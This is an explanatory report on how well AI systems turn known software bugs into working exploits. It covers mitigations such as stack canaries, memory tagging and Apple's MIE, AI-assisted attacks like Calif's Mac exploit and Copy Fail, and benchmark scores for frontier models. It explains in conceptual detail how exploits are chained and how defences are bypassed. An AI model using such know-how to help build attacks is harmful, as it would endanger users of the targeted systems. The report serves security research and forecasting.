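# The gap between AI vulnerability discovery and working AI-written exploits

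## What separates a software bug from a working exploit?

AI systems can find security flaws in software and write programs that use those flaws to break into a computer, but a system can be good at one and poor at the other. The difference matters when forecasting how much AI will help attackers. A forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it resolves as yes or no. If the criteria don't specify whether AI must find a serious bug or write a working attack, two careful people could resolve the question in opposite ways on the same facts. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, the research group Epoch AI warned against conflating the two, because an attacker has to find a weakness and then also design something that takes advantage of it.

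### The basic terms

A bug is any way a program departs from what its programmer intended. Most bugs have nothing to do with security. *SoK* (Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on attacking operating-system kernels, defines a vulnerability as a bug that can have a security consequence for a given attacker with a given goal. (The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.) For example, a flaw that only an administrator can reach is not a vulnerability on a machine where administrators may already do anything, but it is one on a system that restricts its administrators.

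A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or program that shows a flaw is real, often only by making the target crash. An exploit is an input or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to do something the attacker is not permitted to do. These terms are used loosely. People sometimes call a complete exploit a "PoC", and Epoch AI's description of exploit development includes inputs that merely crash a program. A crash can be enough if the attacker only wants to knock a service offline, but attackers usually want more, such as code execution (running instructions of their choice on the target) or local privilege escalation (going from an ordinary account on a machine to full control of it). A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix available yet, and an n-day is one that is already public or patched.

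How much work it takes to turn a vulnerability into an exploit depends a good deal on the type of bug. A logic bug is a flaw in a program's rules, such as a skipped login check, and exploiting one can take almost no work. If a web page that should require a password doesn't, an attacker only has to visit the page. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, and turning one into an exploit can take many steps.

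### One bug, from suspicion to dependable use

A chat application might show previews of the pictures people send. Each picture file contains a number giving the size of its colour palette, and the application reserves that much memory. Another part of the application then copies in all the palette data the file actually holds. If the number is too small, the copy runs past the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is next to it.

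A reviewer, human or machine, notices the mismatch by reading the source code. At this stage the bug is only suspected, because an earlier check may reject a stranger's picture containing the mismatch before it reaches the copying code. Kurmus and colleagues point out that analyzing code without running it yields false positives for this reason, since the analysis can flag flaws that are present in the code but that an attacker cannot reach.

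Next, someone constructs a picture that gets through, and the application crashes. The suspected bug has now been reproduced, and there is a PoC for it. Software often does this step automatically. A fuzzer is a program that feeds a target vast numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones break it, so it finds a bug and a way to trigger it at the same time. Kurmus and colleagues call bug discovery cheap and fast, and cite syzbot, a fuzzing system that searches the Linux kernel for new bugs every day on ordinary hardware. Many bugs are never taken past this stage, sometimes because they can't be and sometimes because nobody has a reason to try. A developer, for example, can fix the palette code from the crash alone.

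An attacker needs to learn how many bytes past the end the overrun can write, and whether the sender of the picture chooses their values. The attacker also needs to know what the application keeps in the neighbouring memory, and whether it uses that data again before detecting an error. If the overrun only ever writes a single zero into unused space, the attacker can't exploit the bug. If the sender controls the length and the content, and the neighbouring memory holds something important, the attacker has an exploit primitive, which is a limited power such as reading memory that should be out of reach. Finding this out has traditionally been manual work because it takes a deep understanding of the code.

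The attacker must then turn that limited power into code execution. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), whose *ExploitGym* benchmark tests AI agents on this part of the work, describe a progression from an overflow of a few bytes, through stronger primitives such as reading and writing memory at will, to unauthorised code execution. They argue that most earlier security benchmarks mainly required reasoning about source code. An exploit writer has to reason about the running program: where it keeps each object in memory, what the processor is holding at a given moment, and which inputs satisfy several tight constraints at once. The writer must also account for mitigations, which are defences that leave a bug in place but make it harder to exploit. Some mitigations hide where things are in memory, and the palette bug can't reveal those locations because it only writes. The attacker may therefore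 need a second vulnerability that leaks information. Kurmus and colleagues describe this pairing as common and note that finding the second flaw can mean going through all the same stages again.

Suppose the attacker can now run code in the process that decodes pictures. The chat application runs that process in a sandbox, a barrier that keeps anyone who takes over a program from controlling the rest of the machine. The attacker's code therefore cannot open the user's messages or files. Escaping requires another flaw, in the sandbox or in the kernel beneath it, and a sandboxed program has fewer ways to reach the kernel than an ordinary one. What the attacker learned about picture palettes is of little use for this second step. The complete attack is an exploit chain, several exploits used in sequence because one alone does not reach the goal.

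An exploit chain that has worked once on its author's machine may fail on other devices, which run different software versions and have different programs competing for memory. A failed attempt may also crash the application in front of its user. Reliability is the share of attempts in which an exploit works under stated conditions. A weaponised exploit is reliable and complete enough to use against real targets, and building one requires testing on many configurations that the attacker may not own.

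### What a crash proves

A crash shows that a program reached a state from which it could not continue. Most attackers do not want this, because they cannot make a stopped program do anything further. The crash might not happen at all in the software people use, because fuzzing teams commonly compile their targets with sanitisers, checks that halt the program at the first improper memory access. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild their ordinary programs without sanitisers, since an attacker cannot exploit a program that halts at once. Without those checks, the same input might do no harm, or it might leave the program running with corrupted memory, which is what an attacker wants.

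ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it. Its creators told Epoch AI in private correspondence that they thought 60–70% of them permit code execution when the standard mitigations are off. By that estimate, about a third would not permit it even without those defences. The estimate should not be applied to bugs in general, because some of the kernel entries come from a programme that collects flaws already known to be exploitable.

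A failed attempt to exploit a bug doesn't show that the bug is safe, either. A verdict of "not exploitable" usually means that the people who tried couldn't do it with the ideas they had. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) lists cases in which much of the security and computer science community was wrongly convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with some memory corruption. One was a flaw in the Apache web server involving a copy of "negative" length. Another was the random flipping of bits in faulty memory chips, which Dullien and a colleague used to take control of the kernel.

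### Exploitation as programming an unintended machine

Dullien's paper also gives a theory of why these judgements are so often wrong. *What are Weird Machines?*, a web page hosted by Dartmouth College, traces the idea back through several years of conference talks. Dullien made it precise.

A programmer has in mind an intended machine, with a set of allowed states and rules for moving between them when input arrives. The only hardware to hand is a general-purpose computer, so the programmer writes a program that imitates the intended machine. Every possible condition of the real computer then belongs to exactly one of three sets:

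Q_cpu = Q_sane ∪ Q_trans ∪ Q_weird

Sane states correspond to states of the intended machine. Transitory states are those the computer passes through between one sane state and the next. Weird states are all the others, and they have no meaning in the programmer's design.

On this account, a vulnerability is a way of moving the computer into a weird state. The program keeps running, but it now applies its normal operations to data they were never meant to handle. The attacker's next inputs act as instructions because they determine which operation runs when. Dullien calls the resulting device a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for it that ends by violating a security property of the original design. In the chat application, the oversized palette puts the software into a weird state, and whatever the attacker sends afterwards is the program.

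Nobody designed the weird machine or wrote a manual for it, so the attacker has to discover its instructions by experiment, and they may be extremely awkward to use. This plausibly explains why exploit writing has been slow, skilled work. It also explains why attackers want code execution, which lets them leave the weird machine and program the processor, whose instructions are well understood.

Dullien illustrates the theory with a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, each a 32-bit number, and gives out a secret to whoever sends the matching password. To be secure, the server should give an attacker who has *n* exchanges with it no more than an *n*/2³² chance of obtaining a particular secret, which is the chance of guessing. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program at any moment and flip any single bit of memory outside a few working registers.

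Dullien wrote two versions of the server that do the same job. One keeps its records in linked lists, in which each record holds the location of the next. A single flipped bit shifts one of those locations by one place, so the server reads a stored secret as a password. Its routine cleanup then overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can send to obtain the defender's secret. The other version keeps its records in a plain array. Dullien proves that an attacker without the flipped bit could match anything achieved with it on this version in at most 10,000 extra exchanges. With four billion possible passwords, those exchanges add about two in a million to the attacker's chance of success.

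The two servers have the same purpose and face the same corruption. They differ only in how their data is arranged, which determines whether an attacker can exploit the bug. Even an accurate bug description with a severity score can leave out this kind of detail. The attacker doesn't divert the program's flow of instructions in either version, so a defence that protects only that flow wouldn't have protected either server.

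The array proof covers a very small program and one kind of attacker. Dullien thinks such proofs are extremely difficult for complex systems, and holds that, with enough time to prepare, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule". That view and the estimate that a third of ExploitGym's bugs will not yield code execution can both be true, because they define exploitation differently. Dullien counts the violation of any security property, by any means, including a bug that only leaks a password. ExploitGym counts only code execution achieved through the one bug supplied.

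### How long the work took people

The best-known human baseline comes from the RAND Corporation. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records from 2002 to 2016 covering more than 200 zero-day exploits, from a private research group they called BUSBY. After finding an exploitable vulnerability, the group took a median of 22 days to develop a fully functioning exploit. Ablon (2017), in conference slides with the same title, put the number of exploits at 207 and added that developers finished over 70% of them within 31 days.

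Specialists took weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit. The effort was worthwhile because the exploits and their vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before becoming public, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stockpile in a year.

The 22-day median is measured from an *exploitable* vulnerability, so it leaves out bugs that the group examined and gave up on. Ablon notes that not all the vulnerabilities ended in an exploit but does not count the failures in the slides, so the median is little guide to the odds of success. The group was also unusual. Ablon treats BUSBY as a stand-in for the hackers of a nation-state and cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. The targets date from 2002 to 2016. Mitigations that arrived around 2007 had already changed which sort of overflow the group exploited, and software has gained further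 defences since. An AI system that starts from a bug known to be exploitable can fairly be compared with the RAND median, with allowance for the age of the targets. The comparison does not extend to a system that starts from unsorted crashes, which is a different task that RAND did not measure.

Ablon's advice to the offensive side was to go back regularly to vulnerabilities thought to be unexploitable. That fits Dullien's theory well.

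### Automatic exploit generation before language models

Researchers tried to automate this work long before language models existed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues started from software updates. A patch changes the faulty code, so comparing a program with its patched version shows where the flaw was. Their system used patches from Windows Update to generate exploits for five Microsoft programs, though they acknowledged that the techniques might not work in every case.

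The method in Sean Heelan's 2009 master's thesis started from a crash. It recorded the program's path to the crash as logical formulas, added a condition describing a successful exploit, and passed everything to a solver, a tool that searches for an input that satisfies them all. In *PhD Thesis*, a later note introducing doctoral work on the same problem, Heelan judged that this works in some settings with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected gadgets, but that its limitations kept it from being a reasonable way to generate exploits for real-world software.

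Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, presented what they called the first end-to-end system for finding bugs and writing exploits for them. They ran it on 14 open-source projects and obtained 16 exploits that seized control of the program's flow of instructions, two of which used previously unknown flaws. The declared purpose was to help developers decide which bugs to fix first, not to attack software. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Exploit Generation*, observed that the bug database of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, listed more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013. A working exploit helps developers prioritize by showing that a particular bug can be used in an attack.

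These successes depended on favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues report that the methods usually handled only certain classes of bug, such as overflows of a particular region of memory, or assumed a fixed type of primitive. They also report that researchers commonly switched off some defences or arranged the program's memory in advance. In the chat application, this would mean deciding beforehand what lies next to the palette and telling the attacker where everything is. Kurmus and colleagues add that the early targets were small, simple programs. Kernels have remained difficult, partly because the code is huge and its internal interfaces keep changing, so an automated method built for one version may not work on another.

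Their survey also shows where the research effort went. It divides the work on kernels into five steps and lists the papers on attempts to automate each step. Some papers appear under more than one.

| Step | What an automated tool has to produce | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the vulnerability | A set of bugs | 20 |
| Trigger it | An input that reaches the flaw | 7 |
| Understand its capability | An account of what the attacker controls | 8 |
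| Choose a strategy | An input that makes the kernel exploitable or reveals needed information | 8 |
| Generate the whole exploit | A program that achieves the attacker's goal | 4 |

Five times as many papers tackled finding bugs as generating exploits, but paper counts reflect fashion and funding as well as difficulty, and a fuzzer is useful to many more people than an exploit generator. Of the conditions the older systems relied on, disabled defences are the least realistic, because current browsers and operating systems come with several defences turned on.

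## How does hardening stop a known bug from being exploited?

Software makers can prevent memory-safety bugs, mainly by using programming languages that rule them out, or they can accept that some bugs will remain and add mitigations. Only mitigations widen the gap between discovery and exploitation, because a person or an AI system can still find the bug, but an attacker has to do more work to exploit it. A safer language reduces both the number of bugs people can find and the number they can exploit.

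*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes an overflow, like the palette bug in the chat application, that Google's engineers caught in an image library before its public release. Android's default memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, surrounds some blocks with guard pages, which no program may touch. The overflow would always have hit a guard page and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have exploited it. Google still fixed the bug and gave it a public vulnerability identifier, so it is included in counts of vulnerabilities even though it could not be exploited. The guard pages also helped the engineers notice the bug by turning silent corruption into a crash. Some Android phones use a different allocator, and Google was still working with manufacturers to make the default one mandatory.

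### Canaries and randomised addresses

When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it will resume afterwards. This return address is kept on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's working data. An overflow in that data can overwrite the return address and make the program resume wherever the attacker chose. A stack canary is a secret number that the compiler places in front of the return address. The program checks the number just before the function returns and shuts down if it has changed.

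Canaries block one route from an overflow to code execution, and only if the attacker doesn't know the secret number and has to overwrite it to reach the return address. They don't protect working data that sits before the number, or anything on the heap, the region from which programs request memory as they run. The chat application would normally keep its palette on the heap, so a canary would not detect that overflow.

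Address randomisation blocks a later step in the attack. The operating system loads a program's code and data at unpredictable locations, so an attacker who can write to memory or redirect the program doesn't know which address to target. The defence depends on those locations staying secret. The system usually moves a whole region as one block, so a single leaked address can reveal where everything else in the region is. The attacker in the palette example might therefore need a second bug that leaks an address. The Linux kernel's location is set when the machine boots, as Wang and colleagues note, so a leaked kernel address stays useful until the next restart. Randomisation also does little against an attack that needs only relative distances, such as overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

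### Control-flow integrity

A program often reads the address of its next instruction from memory, and an attacker who can change that address can divert the program. With control-flow integrity, the compiler works out the legitimate destinations in advance and adds a check before each of these jumps that the address is one of them. Apple's processors use a related defense, pointer authentication, which attaches a cryptographic code to an address so that the processor can detect tampering.

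This stops an attacker who can write to memory from running instructions in an order the programmer never allowed. The protection depends on a short list of legitimate destinations, which is hard to keep short in a large program where many functions look interchangeable to the compiler. It also does nothing against attacks that don't need to divert the program. In a data-only attack, according to Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026), the program goes on executing as designed. The attacker changes the data it uses, such as a record of whether a user is an administrator. Dullien's password server, in the previous section, failed in the same way.

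### Sandboxes

If the other defences fail, a sandbox keeps an attacker who has taken over the confined program from reaching the rest of the machine. Everything the program can legitimately reach remains exposed. In the chat application, an attacker who takes over the picture-decoding process can still see the pictures that pass through it. A flaw in the kernel, which enforces the sandbox, can also let the attacker escape.

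Chrome has an additional sandbox inside V8, the engine that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Objects in V8's memory used to contain raw addresses of other data, so an attacker who corrupted one object could make V8 read or write almost anywhere in the process. Wang and colleagues explain that the heap sandbox replaces those addresses with numbers that select entries in a table. A corrupted number can select the wrong entry but can't point to an arbitrary location. The attacker can still corrupt objects within V8's own region, and the defence relies on V8 handling the table correctly. Researchers have found bugs that break the sandbox, and Wang and colleagues included some in their benchmark.

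Administrators can also keep attackers from reaching a flaw. On Linux, a feature called user namespaces lets an ordinary user act as an administrator inside a private environment and so reach kernel code that would otherwise be off limits. Restricting the feature puts bugs in that code out of reach. Leaving out unneeded kernel components does the same for bugs in those components. *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) describes PinTheft, a 2026 flaw in a networking component that, among common versions of Linux, only Arch Linux includes by default. These restrictions can fail too. The first public exploit for one of a pair of 2026 flaws called Dirty Frag came with a separate way around a restriction on user namespaces.

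### Memory tagging

Memory tagging can stop an attack earlier, at the improper memory access. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), a feature of some Arm-based processors, gives each small piece of memory and each pointer (a stored memory address) one of sixteen tags. Whenever the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's and can halt the program if they differ. In the chat application, the palette's memory and the pointer to it might have tag 5, and the neighbouring memory tag 9. When the copy runs into the neighbour, the tags don't match and the program stops, so the attacker never gets a primitive.

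The defence depends on two blocks having different tags whenever a bug might make the program access one instead of the other, and on the attacker not knowing the tags. A blind guess succeeds one time in sixteen, and each wrong guess can cause a crash that alerts the defender. Tagging doesn't detect an overflow within a single block, because the whole block has one tag. It also doesn't detect the misuse of memory that the program is allowed to change, or errors in memory that the system leaves untagged.

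Apple built Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) around this technology for its A19 and M5 chips. Its engineers, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that the known exploit chains used by mercenary spyware, which is sold to governments, all rely on memory-safety vulnerabilities, on iOS, Windows and Android alike. Such chains cost millions of dollars and are aimed at very few people. Apple said it aimed to make them "immensely more expensive" to develop and maintain, and acknowledged that perfect security does not exist. Apple's own research found that MIE disrupted every public exploit chain against modern iOS. This is strong evidence that MIE disrupts attacks written before it existed, but weaker evidence that it would disrupt attacks designed to get around it.

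### AI-assisted exploits against Apple's defences

In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced the first public exploit of macOS kernel memory corruption to work on an M5 chip with MIE switched on. Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25, and he, Dion Blazakis and Josh Maine had a working exploit by May 1. It combines two vulnerabilities in a data-only attack that escalates privileges locally, so the attacker must already be able to run programs on the Mac.

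The team used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to help identify the bugs and develop the exploit throughout. Calif said the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes. It said getting past MIE without human help was harder because the defence was new, and "this is where human expertise comes in". Calif gave no breakdown of hours or steps. It also didn't report letting the model attempt the whole task alone, so the case doesn't establish that people were indispensable. The few experts working with the model took six days, whereas the group in the RAND study took a median of 22 days against older targets. However, a single published success isn't comparable to a median, and Calif had no similar team working without AI as a comparison.

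Apple has since fixed both vulnerabilities in macOS 26.6. Calif wrote in a July follow-up, *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, that it had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March. It did not say how many it had tried to exploit, so the figure doesn't give a success rate.

Calif went further in October, at the Hexacon conference in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reported that the team demonstrated a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions and gives full control of the device, on an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1. It survived a full restart without a connection to a computer, which no jailbreak of current Apple hardware had done since iOS 9. Such an attack has to escape the sandbox, take over the kernel and defeat hardware protections such as pointer authentication. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that the jailbreak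 also bypassed MIE.

The human share of that work is even less clear. According to WinFuture, AI models, some of them from Anthropic, helped with debugging and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. Calif didn't disclose which models it used. Calif's *iPhone* (2026), the company's own announcement, consists of demonstration videos and a promise to release everything in due time. Reverse engineering and debugging take up much of an exploit writer's time, so the help may have been substantial, but no public source shows whether a person or a model devised the chain.

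### How layers multiply

Defenders stack these protections in the hope that an attacker who gets past one will fail at the next. Suppose researchers find 1,000 memory-safety bugs, and each of three defences, tested alone, makes 80% of them unusable. (The numbers are invented.) If the defences fail independently, the share of bugs that remains usable against all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 8 bugs in 1,000. Three mediocre defences would together be a very good one.

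The multiplication is valid only if getting past one defence makes it no easier to get past the others. Canaries, address randomisation and memory tagging all depend on the attacker not knowing some value held in the computer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 bugs let the attacker read those values, and so defeat all three defences at once. Each defence still stops 80% of the bugs in its own test. It lets 200 through, made up of those 100 and another 100 from the remaining 900. For the remaining 900 bugs, the chance of getting past any one defence is therefore 1 in 9. If the defences fail independently for these, the number of usable bugs is

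100 + 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 101

Now 101 attacks get through, more than twelve times as many as before, although each defence still does as well in its own test. Adding a fourth defence with the same weakness and the same 80% score would only reduce the total to about 100. Adding a sandbox that stopped 80% of attacks regardless of what the attacker could read would reduce it to about 20. A defender therefore gains most from adding a layer that fails for different reasons from the existing ones.

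Calif describes Apple's protections as overlapping filters in the hardware, the kernel, ordinary programs and the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel. Testing the defences together is more informative than testing each one alone, because their separate success rates can't show how far they share the same weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues turned on standard defences, the success of AI agents fell substantially but not to zero.

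An attacker with more bugs to choose from is more likely to have one that is usable despite hardening. On the optimistic figure of 8 in 1,000, a single random bug has a 0.8% chance of being usable. With 100 independent bugs, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Better discovery can therefore make up for strong mitigations, provided that the attacker has the resources to work out which bug is usable. Calif called it inevitable that some of the many bugs AI systems are finding will be powerful enough to survive MIE. Vander Stoep similarly argues that where memory-safety bugs are plentiful in Android, attackers can chain them to get past defences, including those designed to stop memory-safety exploits.

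### Languages that remove the bug

A memory-safe language prevents most of these bugs. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and Rust programs check for others as they run. This protection depends on the compiler being correct and on programmers taking care in sections marked "unsafe", where they do some of the checking. About 4% of the Rust code in Android is in such sections. Code in older languages such as C and C++ gets no benefit unless someone rewrites it.

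Google's figures for Android are the best-known evidence that the approach works. The security vendor ThreatDown reports that Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Vander Stoep reported in November 2025 that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. The year was not quite over, but Android's 90-day patch window made a large revision unlikely. Growth in other kinds of bug can't fully explain the falling share, because the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, and The Hacker News (2025) puts a later annual count at fewer than 50.

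Vander Stoep also compares the languages' rates of memory-safety vulnerabilities. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential vulnerability, the image-library overflow that the guard pages would have stopped. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. The Rust estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single bug, and researchers have had longer to search the older code. But even if nine more bugs were found in the same Rust code, the rate would be 2 per million, still about 500 times lower.

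These gains reduce both discovery and exploitation, and they change the mix of bugs that remain. More than four-fifths of Android's vulnerabilities now involve no memory-safety error, so canaries and memory tags offer little protection against them.

### Logic bugs

Most mitigations detect a symptom of memory corruption, such as a changed canary, a mismatched tag or a jump to a disallowed address. A logic bug produces none of these symptoms, because the program runs as written and the mistake is in its logic.

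Tsytsarkin (2026), in *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit*, describes an example from Apple's systems. A background service handled microphone recording and was supposed to check whether each app had the user's permission. It identified each app by a token the app supplied, so a malicious app could forge the token and pose as the service itself, which was allowed to record without a permission check. The app could then record even after the user had refused permission, and on one version of the system the orange microphone indicator stayed off. Apple described the flaw as "a logic issue" and fixed it in August 2026.

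The bug involved no memory corruption, so canaries, randomised addresses, control-flow integrity and memory tagging could not have blocked it. Rewriting the service in Rust would not have helped, since a Rust program can accept a forged token just as easily. The sandbox confined the app but was of limited use, because sandboxed apps need some way to request the microphone, and the faulty check was in the service that handled those requests. Once someone notices that the service accepts whatever identity an app claims, little work remains to write an exploit. For flaws like this, the number of bugs found is close to the number of possible attacks.

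### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw found with AI assistance and disclosed on April 29, 2026, is harder to classify. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory to avoid fetching them from disk each time. Rice explains that a fault in the kernel's cryptography code lets ordinary users write four chosen bytes at a time into the in-memory copy of a file they can read but not change. By altering the copy of a program that runs with administrator rights, a user can take full control of the machine.

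Copy Fail is a memory-safety bug under the definition used here because it writes outside the intended region, but its cause looks more like a logic bug. Rice traces it and four related flaws to kernel code that changes data in place without checking whether the memory is a shared copy of a file. An attacker can therefore exploit Copy Fail much as if it were a logic bug. On Rice's account, address randomisation, canaries and control-flow integrity would not stop the attack. The attacker chooses a file, so they don't need to discover a secret address. The write doesn't touch a return address, and the kernel never departs from its normal sequence of instructions.

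The finders of Copy Fail advertised their exploit as "732 Bytes to Root on Every Major Linux Distribution". Root is the Linux administrator account, which has full control of the machine. Rice points out that they had compressed and obscured the code to make it that short, so the exploit is less simple than its length suggests. It is still much simpler than Calif's Mac exploit. Both attacks give an ordinary user full control of a machine, but Calif needed two vulnerabilities and a way around defences that the Copy Fail exploit did not have to bypass.

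Rice also counts more than 140 valid public exploits for Copy Fail. But more than 85% of the exploits that Rice's colleagues at the security company VulnCheck reviewed were copies of the original or cosmetic variations on it.

An old bug can become dangerous without any change to the faulty code, as happened with Fragnesia, one of the related flaws. The fix for Dirty Frag opened a new path through the kernel's networking code, which made this long-standing flaw exploitable for the first time. Researchers disclosed Fragnesia on May 13, six days after the kernel's developers merged the fix.

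## How far do AI agents get from a known bug to a working exploit?

Researchers can separate exploitation from discovery by giving an AI agent a known bug and recording what the agent does with it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, look at the results and try again. Scores on these tests range from zero to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in where the test stops, which defences are on, how the researchers chose the bugs and how many attempts each agent gets.

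### Tests that stop at a crash

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) explains that CyberGym counts a crash as success, and cites an early top score of 20%. Neowin later reported scores of 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work (*OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*).

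Scores this close to the maximum can't show much difference between models. Epoch AI found the same problem with many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but those scores barely showed it.

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym but 39.5% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym begins roughly where CyberGym ends, with an input that already triggers the bug. The two benchmarks share many bugs, because Wang and colleagues took most of ExploitGym's ordinary programs from CyberGym's collection. Some of the 46-point difference comes from the choice of bugs, because ExploitGym also includes browser and kernel bugs, and some of its bugs probably can't be exploited at all.

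### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to record how far an agent gets toward a working exploit, even when it fails. They took 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and defined 16 capabilities that an attacker might gain while developing an exploit, grouped into five tiers. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the bug. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use.

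The target is a standalone version of V8, not the whole of Chrome, with V8's heap sandbox, address randomisation and stack canaries all left on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares code execution here to taking over one browser tab. Chrome's outer sandbox would still confine the attacker.

An agent gets credit for a capability only if its code passes an automated check. To test whether an agent can read memory outside the heap sandbox, for example, the grader puts a random number there and has the agent's code fetch it. The grader repeats the check three times, rearranging memory and changing the number, and the code must pass each time, so an exploit that relies on an address copied from an earlier run or a published write-up fails. Agents submitted 429 programs with fixed addresses of this kind in the main experiment, and none earned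 credit.

The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Built a primitive inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Built a primitive outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
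| Executed code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the faulty code is weak evidence of a model's ability, because the patch shows where that code is. The models differed most at the heap sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on 16 bugs but never escaped it. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 bugs and executed code on 18 of them. If the test had counted only triggered bugs, GPT-5.5 would have scored nearly three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview.

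None of the other eight models in the study executed code when run in the standard harness, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. GPT-5.5 did so on one bug when run in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, counted two such bugs on the public leaderboard.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 bugs in the main experiment, which gave it three runs per bug. Anthropic's headline figure was 21, because Cheng and colleagues added the bugs exploited in a second set of three runs, in which the harness prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. The model exploited 16 bugs with these prompts, so the higher combined total probably reflects six attempts per bug instead of three. On the median bug that it exploited in the main experiment, it succeeded in two of three runs. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to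 Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

In the main experiment, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run. Three runs on each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each bug exploited, including the cost of failed runs. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these bugs against the version of V8 then in use.

The publicly available models did best on bugs in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact language that web pages can run alongside JavaScript. They had more trouble even triggering a visible failure from bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, because those bugs make the compiler generate wrong code, which may not cause a crash. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds. For one older bug, it wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits depended partly on chance. Lee and the person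 who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed the same plan but dismissed it as too complex.

### ExploitGym with defences off

Of ExploitGym's 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues turned off the mitigations under study and gave each agent one attempt at each bug, lasting up to two hours. The agent received a description of the bug and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. Each target contained a random secret, called a flag, which the agent could read only by executing code it had no permission to run. A second AI agent then checked the record to see whether the first had used the assigned bug.

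Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17.5%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13.4%. GPT-5.4 came third with 54, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. An estimated 60–70% of the bugs permit code execution with defences off, which would mean Mythos Preview exploited 25–29% of the exploitable bugs. All the models together, including some longer runs, solved 239 tasks, which would be roughly two-fifths of the exploitable bugs.

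The longer runs lasted up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none after that. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, so the time limit made the difference between the two models look smaller than it was.

The two best models solved V8 tasks and ordinary-program tasks at almost the same rate, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview solved 21% of both, and GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the V8 tasks and 14% of the ordinary-program tasks. The kernel was harder, at 6% for Mythos Preview and 11% for GPT-5.5. Other programs constantly change the kernel's memory while an exploit is running, many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

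One of GPT-5.4's successes involved a V8 bug whose supplied input set off one of the extra developer checks in a debug build but only produced a harmless error message in the ordinary build. Someone who judged the bug by that input could easily have dismissed it. The agent worked out the underlying cause and wrote a new input that made V8 read past the end of an object. It built on this until it could read any memory in the process, and finally executed code.

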